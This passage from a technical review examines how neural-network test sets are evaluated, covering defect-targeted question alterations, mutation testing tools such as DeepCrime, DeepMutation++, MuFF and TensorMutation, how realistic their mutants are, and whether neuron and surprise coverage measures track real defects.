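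Paraphrasing makes a fairer baseline, since the reviewers judged that over 99% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The published ratios imply that about 35% of the EMBERS tests ended in a wrong answer, compared with about 20% of the paraphrases. Some of the difference may be spurious, because about 11% of the EMBERS tests had lost information needed to find the answer. Even if all of those tests had produced false failures, about 24% of all EMBERS tests would still have exposed real failures. These figures are approximate, because an automated judge marked the answers and the reviewers agreed with it in 88% of the EMBERS cases they checked. They still suggest that alterations aimed at known defects expose more failures per test than general rewording does.

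Making a qualifier less explicit led to a wrong answer in 66% of tests, and replacing a name with a description did so in 55%. These were the most productive alterations, but they were also among the riskiest because both can easily remove a clue that the system needs. In one faulty test, the language model replaced the year and the scores in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague phrases. Nobody could have worked out which countries the question meant, just as nobody could see a stop sign completely covered by snow.

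Li and colleagues also switched off parts of EMBERS to measure what each contributed. Without web searches during the alteration step, it found 28% fewer failures. But they didn't test a version that replaced only the defect-based alterations with general ones, which would have isolated the value of the catalogue. They also derived the catalogue partly from the two systems they then tested it on, so it may work less well on others. Like Sahu and Carlan, they counted failures rather than defects, and many of the 8,340 wrong answers may share a cause.

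The researchers also tried to repair a model by training it further on runs that EMBERS had generated. It then answered 54.5% of the questions in one set correctly three times in a row, up from 48.5%. On a smaller set of Chinese questions, the figure rose from 60.4% to 69.6%. The training data included successful runs as well as failures, so ordinary practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers didn't test whether the retrained model handled altered questions better.

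## Experiments with deliberately inserted defects

Sahu and Carlan couldn't say what share of the stop-sign recogniser's defects their tests had found, because nobody knew how many there were. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting the defects themselves. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, put a small defect into each one, and run the same tests on every copy. Each altered copy is called a mutant. The more mutants a test set exposes, the better it should be at exposing defects in general.

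### Grading a test set

A tester can make a mutant of Holling's program, which should output 1 if x is less than 10, by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". A test kills the mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's, which happens only at x = 10. The mutation score of a test set is the share of mutants it kills. It measures the quality of the tests, so a tester can calculate it even if the original program has no defects.

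A surviving mutant often points to a gap in the tests, but sometimes the change has no effect that any test could detect. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and try to leave it out of the score. They also try to avoid trivial mutants, which are so badly damaged that almost any test kills them.

Suppose the developers of the stop-sign recogniser do have photographs taken in winter. A tester removes every image with snow from the training data and trains a second recogniser, the mutant, on the rest. If the test set contains no snow either, the two recognisers will score about the same, and the mutant will survive. The tester then knows that the test set needs images with snow, even if the original recogniser handles snow well.

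### The coupling effect

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out in 1978. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write code that is almost right, so small changes to it resemble their real mistakes. The coupling effect is the assumption that tests sensitive enough to detect every simple error will also detect more complex ones. If the coupling effect holds for neural networks, tests designed around the defects in a catalogue would also catch many unlisted ones, which would reduce the main weakness of defect catalogues.

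For ordinary programs, the evidence for coupling is good. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* cites experiments on several Java projects, in which test sets with higher mutation scores also detected more real faults, and a study at Google, where tests that killed mutants also detected real bugs. For neural networks, researchers used mutants in place of real defects for years before anyone measured how well the two corresponded.

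### Defects inserted before or after training

A tester can insert a defect into the training data or training program before training the network, or alter the network after training. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed both methods and tried them on three networks that classify small images. It did not establish how the inserted defects compare with those that people introduce by mistake.

DeepCrime, a mutation tool from 2021, inserts defects before training. Its operators, the types of change it can make, come from 793 real faults, according to Jahangirova and colleagues. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime's developers proposed 35 operators and implemented 24, drawing mainly on the taxonomy of Humbatova and colleagues.

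| What DeepCrime changes | Operators | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 5 | Give some of the images wrong labels |
| Training settings | 4 | Lower the learning rate |
| Activation functions | 3 | Remove the function from one layer |
| Regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data | 5 | Change how many neurons training switches off at random |
| Weights | 3 | Start training from different initial values |
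| Loss function | 1 | Replace it with another |
| Optimisation, the procedure that adjusts the weights | 2 | Replace the procedure |
| Validation | 1 | Train without the separate data that developers use to check progress |

The data operators work with percentages and labels. One deletes a chosen percentage of the training examples, but none deletes examples by condition, such as all those with snow, so a tester would have to make the mutant for the winter example by hand.

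DeepMutation++ alters trained networks, using eight operators for ordinary networks and nine for recurrent ones, which process sequences. The eight add noise to weights, shuffle weights, silence a neuron, reverse a neuron's output, swap two neurons, or remove, add or duplicate a layer. These changes take little time because the tester doesn't have to retrain the network. But developers don't set weights by hand, so no ordinary mistake would produce a network with shuffled weights. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MuFF* that such changes are hard to connect to real faults. Their tool, MuFF, also alters trained networks, but it weakens selected weights or neurons by a finely adjustable amount, so it can produce milder defects.

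### Why killing needs statistics

A program normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, but training a network is partly random. If a developer trains the same network twice, the two versions will disagree about some images, even without an inserted defect. A single image that the mutant gets wrong and the original gets right is therefore poor evidence that the inserted defect caused the error.

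Some operators add further randomness by choosing at random which neurons to alter. Kim and colleagues applied the DeepMutation++ operator that reverses neurons' outputs to the same digit-reading network twice, and the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. When they applied it once each to two separately trained copies of the network, the difference was 63 points. Yet DeepMutation++ treats each altered network as a separate mutant and counts it as killed for a class, such as the digit 7, if it misclassifies even one test image of that class that the original network classified correctly.

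DeepCrime uses a statistical definition instead. It trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares their scores on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if

p-value < α and effect size ≥ β

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. The effect size is the difference relative to the normal variation between training runs. The tester chooses the limits α and β in advance.

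Suppose the original averages 97% accuracy and both versions typically vary by half a percentage point from run to run. If the mutant averages 96%, the difference is twice the normal variation and the test set kills it. If the mutant averages 96.8%, it survives, because a difference this small would arise by chance about one time in five.

The statistical definition has a disadvantage for safety-critical components, because it usually compares averages over the whole test set, which can hide failures on rare inputs. A mutant that misses every stop sign in snow could survive even if the test set contains such images. Testers could avoid this by calculating the score separately for each condition.

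DeepCrime also varies the strength of a defect. For example, it can add noise to different shares of the training data. Suppose the training data themselves are enough to kill every mutant with noise in at least 30% of the examples, but the test set kills only those with at least 50%. Kim and colleagues calculate the test set's mutation score for this operator as

(1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71

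The training data are the benchmark because a network should react most strongly to the examples it learned from. DeepCrime treats a mutant as probably equivalent if even these examples can't kill it. The overall score is the average over all operators.

### What the mutants cost

With 20 training runs per mutant, 100 mutants require 2,000 runs. If one run takes a day, that is more than five years on a single machine. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) quotes a comparison from a study of TEASMA, a test method. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime.

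Running the tests can also take a lot of computation. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran nearly 5,000 mutants on 10,000 inputs each. These roughly 50 million executions took about three weeks on a powerful server.

MuFF is designed to use little computation and still give statistically reliable results. It applies each change to several trained copies of the original network and makes more copies of the mutant until the estimate of its average performance is stable. It also searches for a strength of change at which the mutant can be killed, but not trivially. Kim and colleagues report that MuFF generates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

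Fast mutants are useful only if they can distinguish good test sets from poor ones. Researchers call this property sensitivity. They take a strong test set and turn it into a weak one by keeping only the inputs about which the network is confident. Then they calculate

sensitivity = (strong set's mutation score − weak set's mutation score) / strong set's mutation score

If the strong set scores 0.8 and the weak set 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that MuFF's mutants were on average 25 percentage points more sensitive than DeepCrime's and 60 points more sensitive than those of DeepMutation++. The realism study describes MuFF as slightly less sensitive than DeepCrime, which contradicts Kim and colleagues' figure. But sensitivity doesn't show whether a mutant resembles a real defect. A test set could become very good at detecting weakened neurons and still miss the effects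 of wrong labels.

### How closely mutants resemble real faults

According to the coupling effect, tests that kill mutants will also expose real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, December 2025, since revised) tested this prediction on 86 real faults from four public collections, each with a faulty and a repaired version. The fault was in the training data in 19 cases and in the training program in 67. All the networks were classifiers, and some were trained on standard datasets such as the German traffic-sign benchmark that Sahu and Carlan used.

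The researchers used the repaired version as the original network, made mutants of it with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, and checked whether the inputs that killed the mutants also exposed the real fault. They used DeepMutation++ once with its default settings and once with a range of strengths up to the most extreme. To allow for randomness, they trained each version five times and gave every test input a killing probability, which is the share of the five runs in which the original classifies the input correctly and the altered version doesn't. They calculated a killing probability for the real fault in the same way.

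They then compared the mutant with the real fault using two measures:

coupling strength = (sum of the smaller probabilities) / (sum of the mutant's probabilities)

behavioural similarity = (sum of the smaller probabilities) / (sum of the larger probabilities)

The table shows how this works for a test set of three inputs.

| Input | Killing probability, mutant | Killing probability, real fault | Smaller | Larger |
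| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The coupling strength is 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625, and the behavioural similarity is 1.0 / 2.2, or about 0.45. Similarity is lower because input 3 exposes the real fault but never kills the mutant, and coupling strength leaves out such inputs. A very mild mutant can therefore have perfect coupling. If only input 1 killed it, in one of the five runs, its coupling strength would be 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, but its similarity would be 0.2 / 1.6, or about 0.13.

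For each fault and each tool, the researchers calculated the median of each measure over all the tool's mutants. The next table shows how often DeepCrime had the highest median.

| Collection | Where the faults are | Number of faults | DeepCrime has highest coupling | DeepCrime has highest similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CleanML | Training data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
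| DeepLocalize | Training program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | Training program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | | 86 | 56 | 64 |

Defects inserted before training (DeepCrime) resembled real faults more closely than changes to trained weights (DeepMutation++) did. The win counts somewhat favour DeepCrime because the researchers awarded it every tie. For seven faults, both measures were close to zero, often because the network's accuracy stayed perfect regardless of the changes made to it, so some of DeepCrime's wins may be ties at zero. The tie rule doesn't affect the significance tests, which compared the medians directly and favoured DeepCrime on both measures against both settings of DeepMutation++ (p < 0.001).

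The researchers justify the tie rule on the grounds that DeepCrime more often produced exceptionally realistic mutants, with coupling close to 1. They use the same argument to discount most of the faults for which DeepMutation++ had the higher median. But DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, while DeepMutation++ produced 30 with its default settings and 16 with the range of strengths. With so many more mutants, DeepCrime would probably have produced more exceptionally realistic ones even if its typical mutant had been no more realistic.

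The absolute values matter more to a tester than which tool scored higher. Even the best DeepCrime operators had a median coupling of about 0.60, so about 40% of a mutant's killing probability, summed over all inputs, has no counterpart in the real fault. Median similarity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the operator. The best DeepMutation++ operators reached about 0.50 for coupling and 0.18 for similarity. Tests that kill mutants are therefore often relevant to a real fault, but most mutants reproduce only a small part of its behaviour.

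Both measures were lower for faults in training data, and similarity stayed below 0.4. These faults included missing values, duplicates and inconsistent entries, which DeepCrime's data operators only partly imitate. They differ from gaps where a whole condition, such as snow, is missing from the data, so the result provides little evidence about such gaps. Nobody yet knows how well mutants represent real defects of that kind.

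The values may be modest partly because real faults are often more complex than mutants. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, whereas a faulty program may combine a wrong loss function, a wrong activation function and a poor learning rate. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest that applying DeepCrime several times could produce such combinations.

### Learned mutants and a random control

Ahmed and colleagues designed TensorMutation to predict what a DeepCrime mutant would look like without training it. They first made 25,252 pairs of networks, each an original and its DeepCrime mutant. Both networks in a pair started from the same random values, so every weight in the mutant corresponded to one in the original. They then trained another network on these pairs to predict how each kind of defect changes the weights. To make a new mutant, a tester gives this predictor a trained network and the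 name of a defect, then adds the predicted changes to the trained network's weights.

On nine networks that the system had never seen, its predictions had a median error of 1.03, slightly worse than the score of 1 for predicting no change at all, though the predicted changes tended to be in roughly the right direction. The researchers then compared the mutants with 12 real faults. As a control, they also altered the weights by the same amount as TensorMutation but in random directions.

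| Method | Median similarity to the real fault |
| --- | --- |
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++ is statistically significant, but its leads over DeepCrime and the random changes aren't. With only 12 faults, the lack of significance doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The researchers could learn nothing from two of the faults, because the test set for one had only seven inputs and the test set for the other repeated the same two inputs a hundred times on average.

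The most informative result is that the random control came almost as close to real faults as DeepCrime did, although the control's changes represent no particular mistake. The researchers didn't test the difference between the two, but the result suggests that much of the similarity in the earlier study may not come from imitating the right defect. A likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for any version of a network, so almost any damage makes it fail on those first. If so, a test set with many blurred and half-hidden stop signs would kill many kinds of mutant without showing that the tester had understood any of the defects. The earlier study had no random control, so its coupling values may partly reflect such hard inputs too.

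DeepCrime also scores low because its mutants are fairly mild, since the tool looks for ones that are possible to kill but not trivial. For four of the five defect4ML faults examined for severity, the real fault caused about 4 to 120 times as many failures as the DeepCrime mutants. Similarity can't exceed the ratio of the smaller failure total to the larger, so a mild mutant of a severe fault scores low even if every input that kills it also exposes the fault.

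So far, TensorMutation supports only simple networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It currently has 11 operators, all of which alter the training program, and cannot yet imitate flaws in training data.

### Selecting better mutants

A tester can also save time by making only the most useful mutants. In their study of selective mutation, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues judge usefulness by two qualities. Realism is the behavioural similarity to a real fault. Resistance measures how hard a mutant is to kill:

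resistance = (1 − average killing probability) × (1 − average share of mutants killed by the inputs that kill this one)

If an input kills a mutant with an average probability of 0.1, and the inputs that kill it also kill 20% of all mutants on average, the mutant's resistance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Resistant mutants are good for improving tests because only unusual inputs kill them, but realistic mutants are better for research that needs a substitute for real faults.

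Realism and resistance were largely independent. A group of similar settings passed the selection only if at least a quarter of its mutants reached the median on both qualities. For example, changing the number of passes through the training data was one of the most realistic operators in the earlier study, but none of its settings passed.

Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues chose the settings using three of the fault collections and tested them on defect4ML. The number of mutants fell 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while the median resistance and realism hardly changed. The share of mutants that scored well on both measures rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

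This gain is modest. The percentages imply that the full set contained about 1,090 good mutants and the selection about 580, so the selection lost almost half of the good ones. A random selection of the same size would have kept about 485. Most of the saving therefore comes from making fewer mutants, and a team with little computing time could get much of it by drawing a random sample.

### Using mutants to find new tests

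When a mutant survives, the tester can look for inputs that the original model handles correctly and the mutant doesn't, and add them to the test set. *DeepMetis* presents a tool that extends a test set to raise its mutation score. The tool uses DeepCrime's mutants because their operators come from real faults and the statistical definition of killing makes the results more reliable.

TopoMap, the tool by De Vita and colleagues, starts from the inputs instead. It compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and groups similar inputs together. Of the possible groupings, it chooses the one whose groups another network can tell apart most reliably. The resulting map doesn't depend on the component being tested. In a map of handwritten digits, neighbouring groups contain digits written in a similar style.

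De Vita and colleagues used DeepCrime mutants to test whether failures cluster in particular groups of inputs. For each mutant, they ranked the groups by the share of inputs that the mutant got wrong more often than the original did. They then added groups one by one until the inputs in them killed the mutant. On average, this took about 9% of the test inputs. Random sets of the same size killed a mutant 65% of the time.

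The map's success rate was 100% only because the researchers kept adding groups until the mutant was killed. They also ranked the groups using the mutant's errors, which a tester can't do for an unknown defect. The comparison with random sets therefore shows that failures are concentrated, but it greatly overstates how much a tester would gain.

The same groups kept recurring, which is a fairer sign of practical value. For handwritten digits, one group out of 90 helped to kill 68% of the mutants. For a network that steers a car in a simulator, one group out of nine helped to kill 65%, but for small colour photographs the best group helped to kill only 27%. A tester with little time to label images could start with such groups, since they expose many different defects. The recurrence also fits the idea that some inputs are hard for any damaged network. De Vita and colleagues suggest that a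 change to the whole training process can do the most harm where examples were already difficult to learn.

The advantage over random selection was about 58 percentage points for handwritten digits and for news articles, but only 12 points for the steering network, the one driving task where the method might have mattered for safety. The map needed 30% of the inputs for that network, and random sets of that size already killed 88% of the mutants. The advantage was smaller still for estimating the direction of a person's gaze, where random sets did almost as well.

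TopoMap also addressed the problem that an average can hide a defect. Some mutants of the digit reader had survived the complete test set because the many unaffected inputs diluted the effect of those that exposed the defect. Selected groups of inputs killed these mutants in 93% of attempts, compared with 4% for random sets of the same size. For the steering network, neither method killed any of the surviving mutants.

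Some of these extra kills may be due to chance. A mutant will always look worse on inputs that were chosen because it happened to do worse on them, and De Vita and colleagues describe no fresh training runs to check the chosen groups. A tester who has a defect model can avoid this problem by choosing the group before seeing any results. For example, a high error rate on stop signs in snow is much stronger evidence if the tester had already decided to examine them.

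### Whether the analogy with programs holds

Panichella and Liem argued in 2021 that the basic assumptions of mutation testing don't carry over directly to machine learning, and the realism study accepts the point. A mutant of an ordinary program contains a small change to code that a programmer wrote. A network's weights come from training, so there is no clear equivalent of a programmer who gets them almost right. A small change to the training program can also alter every weight, while a large one may make no measurable difference. Because training is random, whether a test kills a mutant can vary from one training run to the next.

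Researchers have addressed the last difficulty fairly convincingly by repeating the training and estimating killing probabilities. With five runs, the estimate can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

No programmer writes a network's trained weights, but developers do write training programs and collect data, and DeepCrime's operators copy mistakes that developers have reported. This is a good reason to prefer DeepCrime to tools that alter trained weights. However, an operator can copy a developer's mistake and still produce a network that fails on different inputs from the network with the real mistake. The competent programmer hypothesis is also doubtful for ordinary programs. Ahmed and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which even chains of small changes failed to reproduce most real faults.

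Only measurements can show whether the coupling effect holds, and those available support a weak version of it. Tests that kill a mutant expose a real fault more often when the mutant's defect was inserted before training, but the overlap is far from complete, and random damage may explain much of the overlap. A mutation score is therefore useful for identifying which inserted defects a test set would miss, but it is much weaker evidence that the same tests would catch a defect that is not in the catalogue.

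## Experiments comparing coverage with the defects found

Defect catalogues and mutation tools only include defects that somebody has already thought of. Supporters of coverage hope it will help testers find others. A program runs the test images through the component and records how much of the network they exercise, which requires no list of defects or labelled images. The tester then adds images that exercise more of the network, and these may trigger behaviour that no expert would have thought to test. This only helps if test sets with higher coverage also find more defects, and several teams have tried to measure whether they do.

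### Where neuron coverage came from

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* because code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. For most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The code only does arithmetic with the weights, which store what the network has learned.

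Their example is a network that sorts images into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to red areas. If the network mistakes a clown for a car, ordinary tests will rarely reveal the error, because few photographs contain a red nose. A search for unusual neuron activity could find it even if nobody had thought to test clowns. This would also partly address the concern of Willers and colleagues that a scene may look ordinary to every expert and still be critical for the network.

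The tool DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It starts with an unlabelled image that they all classify the same way and calculates how each pixel affects their outputs. It then changes the pixels to make one network disagree with the others and to activate inactive neurons. The disagreement serves as the oracle, since at least one of the networks must be wrong. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left for the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

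On 15 networks and five datasets, the tool found thousands of errors, averaging less than a second per error on a laptop. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%. These results show that the tool works, but not that coverage was the reason, because the tool also searches directly for inputs on which the networks disagree. Pei and colleagues write that high coverage alone may not produce many errors. They include it so that the search doesn't keep finding new versions of the same error.

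### Two measures and a worked example

Neuron coverage depends on a threshold t that the tester chooses:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

A finer measure from 2018, k-multisection coverage, also takes account of how strongly each neuron responds. The tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divides this range into k equal sections. Then

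k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test input reaches, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose part of a stop-sign recogniser has three neurons, and each neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1 on the training data. The threshold is 0.5 and k is 4, so each range is split into four equal sections at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Test image | Neuron A (red areas) | Neuron B (eight-sided shapes) | Neuron C (white speckles) |
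| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign in sunshine | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stop sign in shade | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Pale gravel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stop sign in snow | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The first image activates A and B, and the gravel image activates C, so these two images give 100% neuron coverage. The first three images together reach three sections of A, three of B and two of C, so k-multisection coverage is 8/12, or 67%.

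Now the tester adds the stop sign in snow, and the recogniser misses it. Neither score changes, because earlier images have already reached the second section of A and the third sections of B and C. The image is the first to activate B and C together, but neither measure counts combinations. The version Sahu and Carlan used counts pairs of neurons, so it would register the image. The clown presents the same difficulty, because separate pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would already cover both neurons involved.

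Other measures are based on unusual neuron outputs. Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons above or below their range on the training data, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the high side. Surprise coverage is based on how far the neurons' response to each test input is from their responses to the training data. These distances are divided into buckets, and the coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test.

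### Validating the clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar wrong predictions into clusters, treated each cluster as one fault, and compared coverage with the number of clusters. Their clustering program leaves isolated errors ungrouped, and the number of clusters depends on its settings. They tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and kept the one that produced the most compact and clearly separated clusters. This gave between 85 and 187 clusters for each of six network-dataset pairs.

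If the errors in a cluster share a cause, training on some of them should correct the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on two networks that classify small colour photographs, using the ten largest clusters from each. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

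| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Average accuracy on the other clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

Before retraining, accuracy was zero everywhere because the clusters contain only errors. Any retraining would probably improve it somewhat, since training is partly random and a second run gets different images wrong. The large difference between the two columns is therefore better evidence than the rise from zero. It shows that the clusters capture something the network can learn separately.

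The clusters may capture something fairly simple. The clustering uses each image's correct and predicted labels as well as its visual features, so a cluster may consist largely of images of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. Extra training on such images would make the network more likely to predict "cat" in similar cases, whatever had caused the confusion.

### Clusters and catalogue entries

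A cluster is a group of failures that look alike, whereas an entry in a defect catalogue usually names a cause or a condition, so the two need not match. If the training data for a traffic-sign recogniser contain no snow, the network may mistake snowy stop signs for one kind of sign and snowy speed limits for another. Clustering would probably separate these errors, although one defect caused them all. Conversely, a cluster of misread stop signs could result from both wrong labels and a poor loss function.

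The method can also form clusters only from errors that somebody has already observed and labelled. If neither the training data nor the test data include snow, the method has no errors in snow to group and counts no defect. The errors that the program leaves ungrouped also matter for a safety-critical component, because a rare and dangerous failure may occur only once in the data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept that they underestimate the number of faults, and consider this tolerable because frequent errors matter more to testers. That is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs of clothes, but less so for one that detects pedestrians.

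It seems fairest to treat a cluster as a symptom of a defect, but counting clusters is still better than counting individual wrong predictions.

### Test sets of equal size

Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each set, they calculated seven coverage measures and counted the clusters with at least one image in the set. Among sets of the same size, they calculated the rank correlation between each coverage measure and the number of clusters. The correlation is 1 if higher coverage always goes with more clusters and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

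Six combinations of network and dataset, five sizes and seven measures gave 210 correlations. Only 18 were positive and statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage has some relation to the number of clusters, but no measure worked reliably. The best, k-multisection coverage, had a significant positive correlation in 5 of its 30 settings, compared with 2 for neuron coverage and none for one form of surprise coverage.

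Earlier studies had reported better results for coverage, but mostly with adversarial images. Such images often produce unusual neuron outputs, so they raise many coverage scores. The test sets here contained only natural images, which are closer to what a camera on a car records.

The same experiment included a measure of how varied the images in a test set are. A general-purpose network describes each image by a list of numbers, which forms one row of a table V. Then

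geometric diversity = determinant of (V × V transposed)

When two images are each described by two numbers, their diversity is the square of the area of the parallelogram formed by drawing the descriptions as arrows from the same point. The descriptions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1, the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.01, and two identical images give 0. The tester can calculate diversity without running the component or labelling anything.

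Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters in all 30 settings, but the correlations were modest. They were between 0.25 and 0.39 for the two networks that recognise handwritten digits, the one that recognises clothes and the 12-layer photograph network. With a correlation of 0.3, the more diverse of two random test sets finds more clusters roughly 60% of the time.

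Even this advantage may come partly from how defects were measured. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used features from the same general-purpose network to calculate diversity and to form the error clusters, so a set of widely separated images might reach more clusters whatever the component's defects. They checked for this by clustering all the test images, including the correctly classified ones. Test sets that reached more of these general clusters didn't contain errors from significantly more of the error clusters. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two of the networks and didn't use geometric diversity itself. Results with a different way of grouping errors would be more convincing.

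### Coverage as a calibrated predictor

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some coverage measures, using the same method of counting defects. Their aim was to tell engineers whether an unlabelled test set is good enough to be worth labelling. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on its training data, cluster the errors, and draw a large number of subsets of different sizes. Calculate each subset's score on a chosen measure and the share of the clusters that it reaches.
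2. Fit a curve, or a set of rules, that predicts this share from the score.
3. Calculate the score of the new test set and read off the share of defects that it should find, with a margin of uncertainty.

The experiments used four measures on eight combinations of network and dataset. One was a mutation score from DeepMutation++, which alters trained weights, and two were forms of surprise coverage. The fourth, input distribution coverage, is similar to counting pairs of conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), but it counts combinations of features that a separate network learned from the training images.

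| Measure | Lowest R² between predicted and actual share | Typical error of the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 9 percentage points |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 17 points |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 18 points |

The second form of surprise coverage, which uses the probability of a response instead of its distance, didn't accurately predict the share of defects a test set would find. An R² of 1 would mean that predicted and actual shares lie on a straight line, but the predictions could still all be too high, so the typical error is more useful to an engineer. If the mutation score predicts that a test set will find 80% of the defects, the true figure may well be 71% or 89%.

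The mutation score did well even though its mutants correspond to no particular mistake and resemble real faults less than DeepCrime's do. A measure can evidently be useful for grading test sets without imitating defects accurately. But the raw score isn't enough, because its relationship to defects was often far from linear and varied greatly between networks. The score also depends on the formula used. In one example with two mutants, four images of digits kill both, which gives a score of 1 by the standard formula but only 0.25 by a formula that also counts the classes of digit.

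Distance-based surprise coverage is the measure that never had a significant positive correlation in the experiment with test sets of equal size. Test set size may explain much of this contradiction. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues deliberately used subsets ranging from very small to large enough to reach nearly every cluster. They divided surprise into 1,000 buckets, so a set of 100 images can't cover more than 10% of them, while a larger set can cover many more. Larger sets also contain more kinds of error. Coverage and defects would therefore rise together even if coverage only reflected the number of images.

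The results for sets of equal size are more relevant to a tester choosing between two sets of 200 images. The calibrated method is meant for deciding when to stop collecting images. Its predictions would have to be better than those based on the number of images alone to justify the extra calculation.

The method also assumes that the test data resemble the training data, which excludes the defects for which catalogues are most useful. If the training data contain no snow, a test set without a single snowy sign could still receive a prediction of 95%, because the figure covers only defects that are visible in the training data. Engineers have to repeat the calibration whenever they change the network. All the networks in the study were at least 77% accurate on their test sets. Neuron coverage wasn't among the four measures, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite earlier evidence against it,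 so their results don't support its use.

### The dispute over Neural Coverage

In 2023 Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, which needs neither a threshold nor sections. For each layer, it averages the sizes of the covariances between the neurons' outputs, which describe how much the outputs vary and how much they vary together. It then adds up these averages across all layers. In the team's experiments, it outperformed older measures.

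Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that the measure they re-examine isn't really a coverage measure, because its value can fall when a tester adds tests. For a single neuron, the measure is the variance of its output. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set can expose everything the smaller one could.

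Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores the other two and reports 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the program reports 25, then accepts the other two and reports 62.5. In experiments with three networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest values was at most 4.22% for small photographs and 10.42% for ImageNet, a larger dataset. A tester could avoid this variation by fixing the order, but two different test sets have no common order, so comparing them would remain a problem.

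The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues addressed this in their original paper, arguing that coverage of a network isn't directly comparable to coverage of code and that developers should aim for the highest value. Kim and colleagues agree that, apart from the problem of falling values, a high value can be a useful target for a program that generates tests. They also found that the last layer accounts for over 89% of the total, although the measure is supposed to represent all the layers.

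Their other objection is that Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets by assumed quality, then checked which measures reproduced the ranking. For example, they assumed that ordinary test images are better than images with small adversarial changes that the network still classifies correctly. When Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 DeepCrime mutants, the ordinary images killed 44 and the altered ones killed 46. This result undermines the assumption that the ordinary images are better, although a difference of two mutants hardly shows that the altered ones are.

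These findings show that Neural Coverage is hard to interpret, but they do not show that test sets with a high value find few defects. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage measures by how well they respond to test sets that reveal different numbers of real or deliberately inserted faults. Such experiments would be the first to connect coverage systematically with the defect catalogues.

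### Coverage in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage measures on language models with up to seven billion weights, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are very different from those that process a car's camera images, and the largest dates from 2023, but the experiment separates two explanations that studies of images had often confused. When a tester adds misclassified inputs, coverage may rise because the inputs cause errors or merely because they are new.

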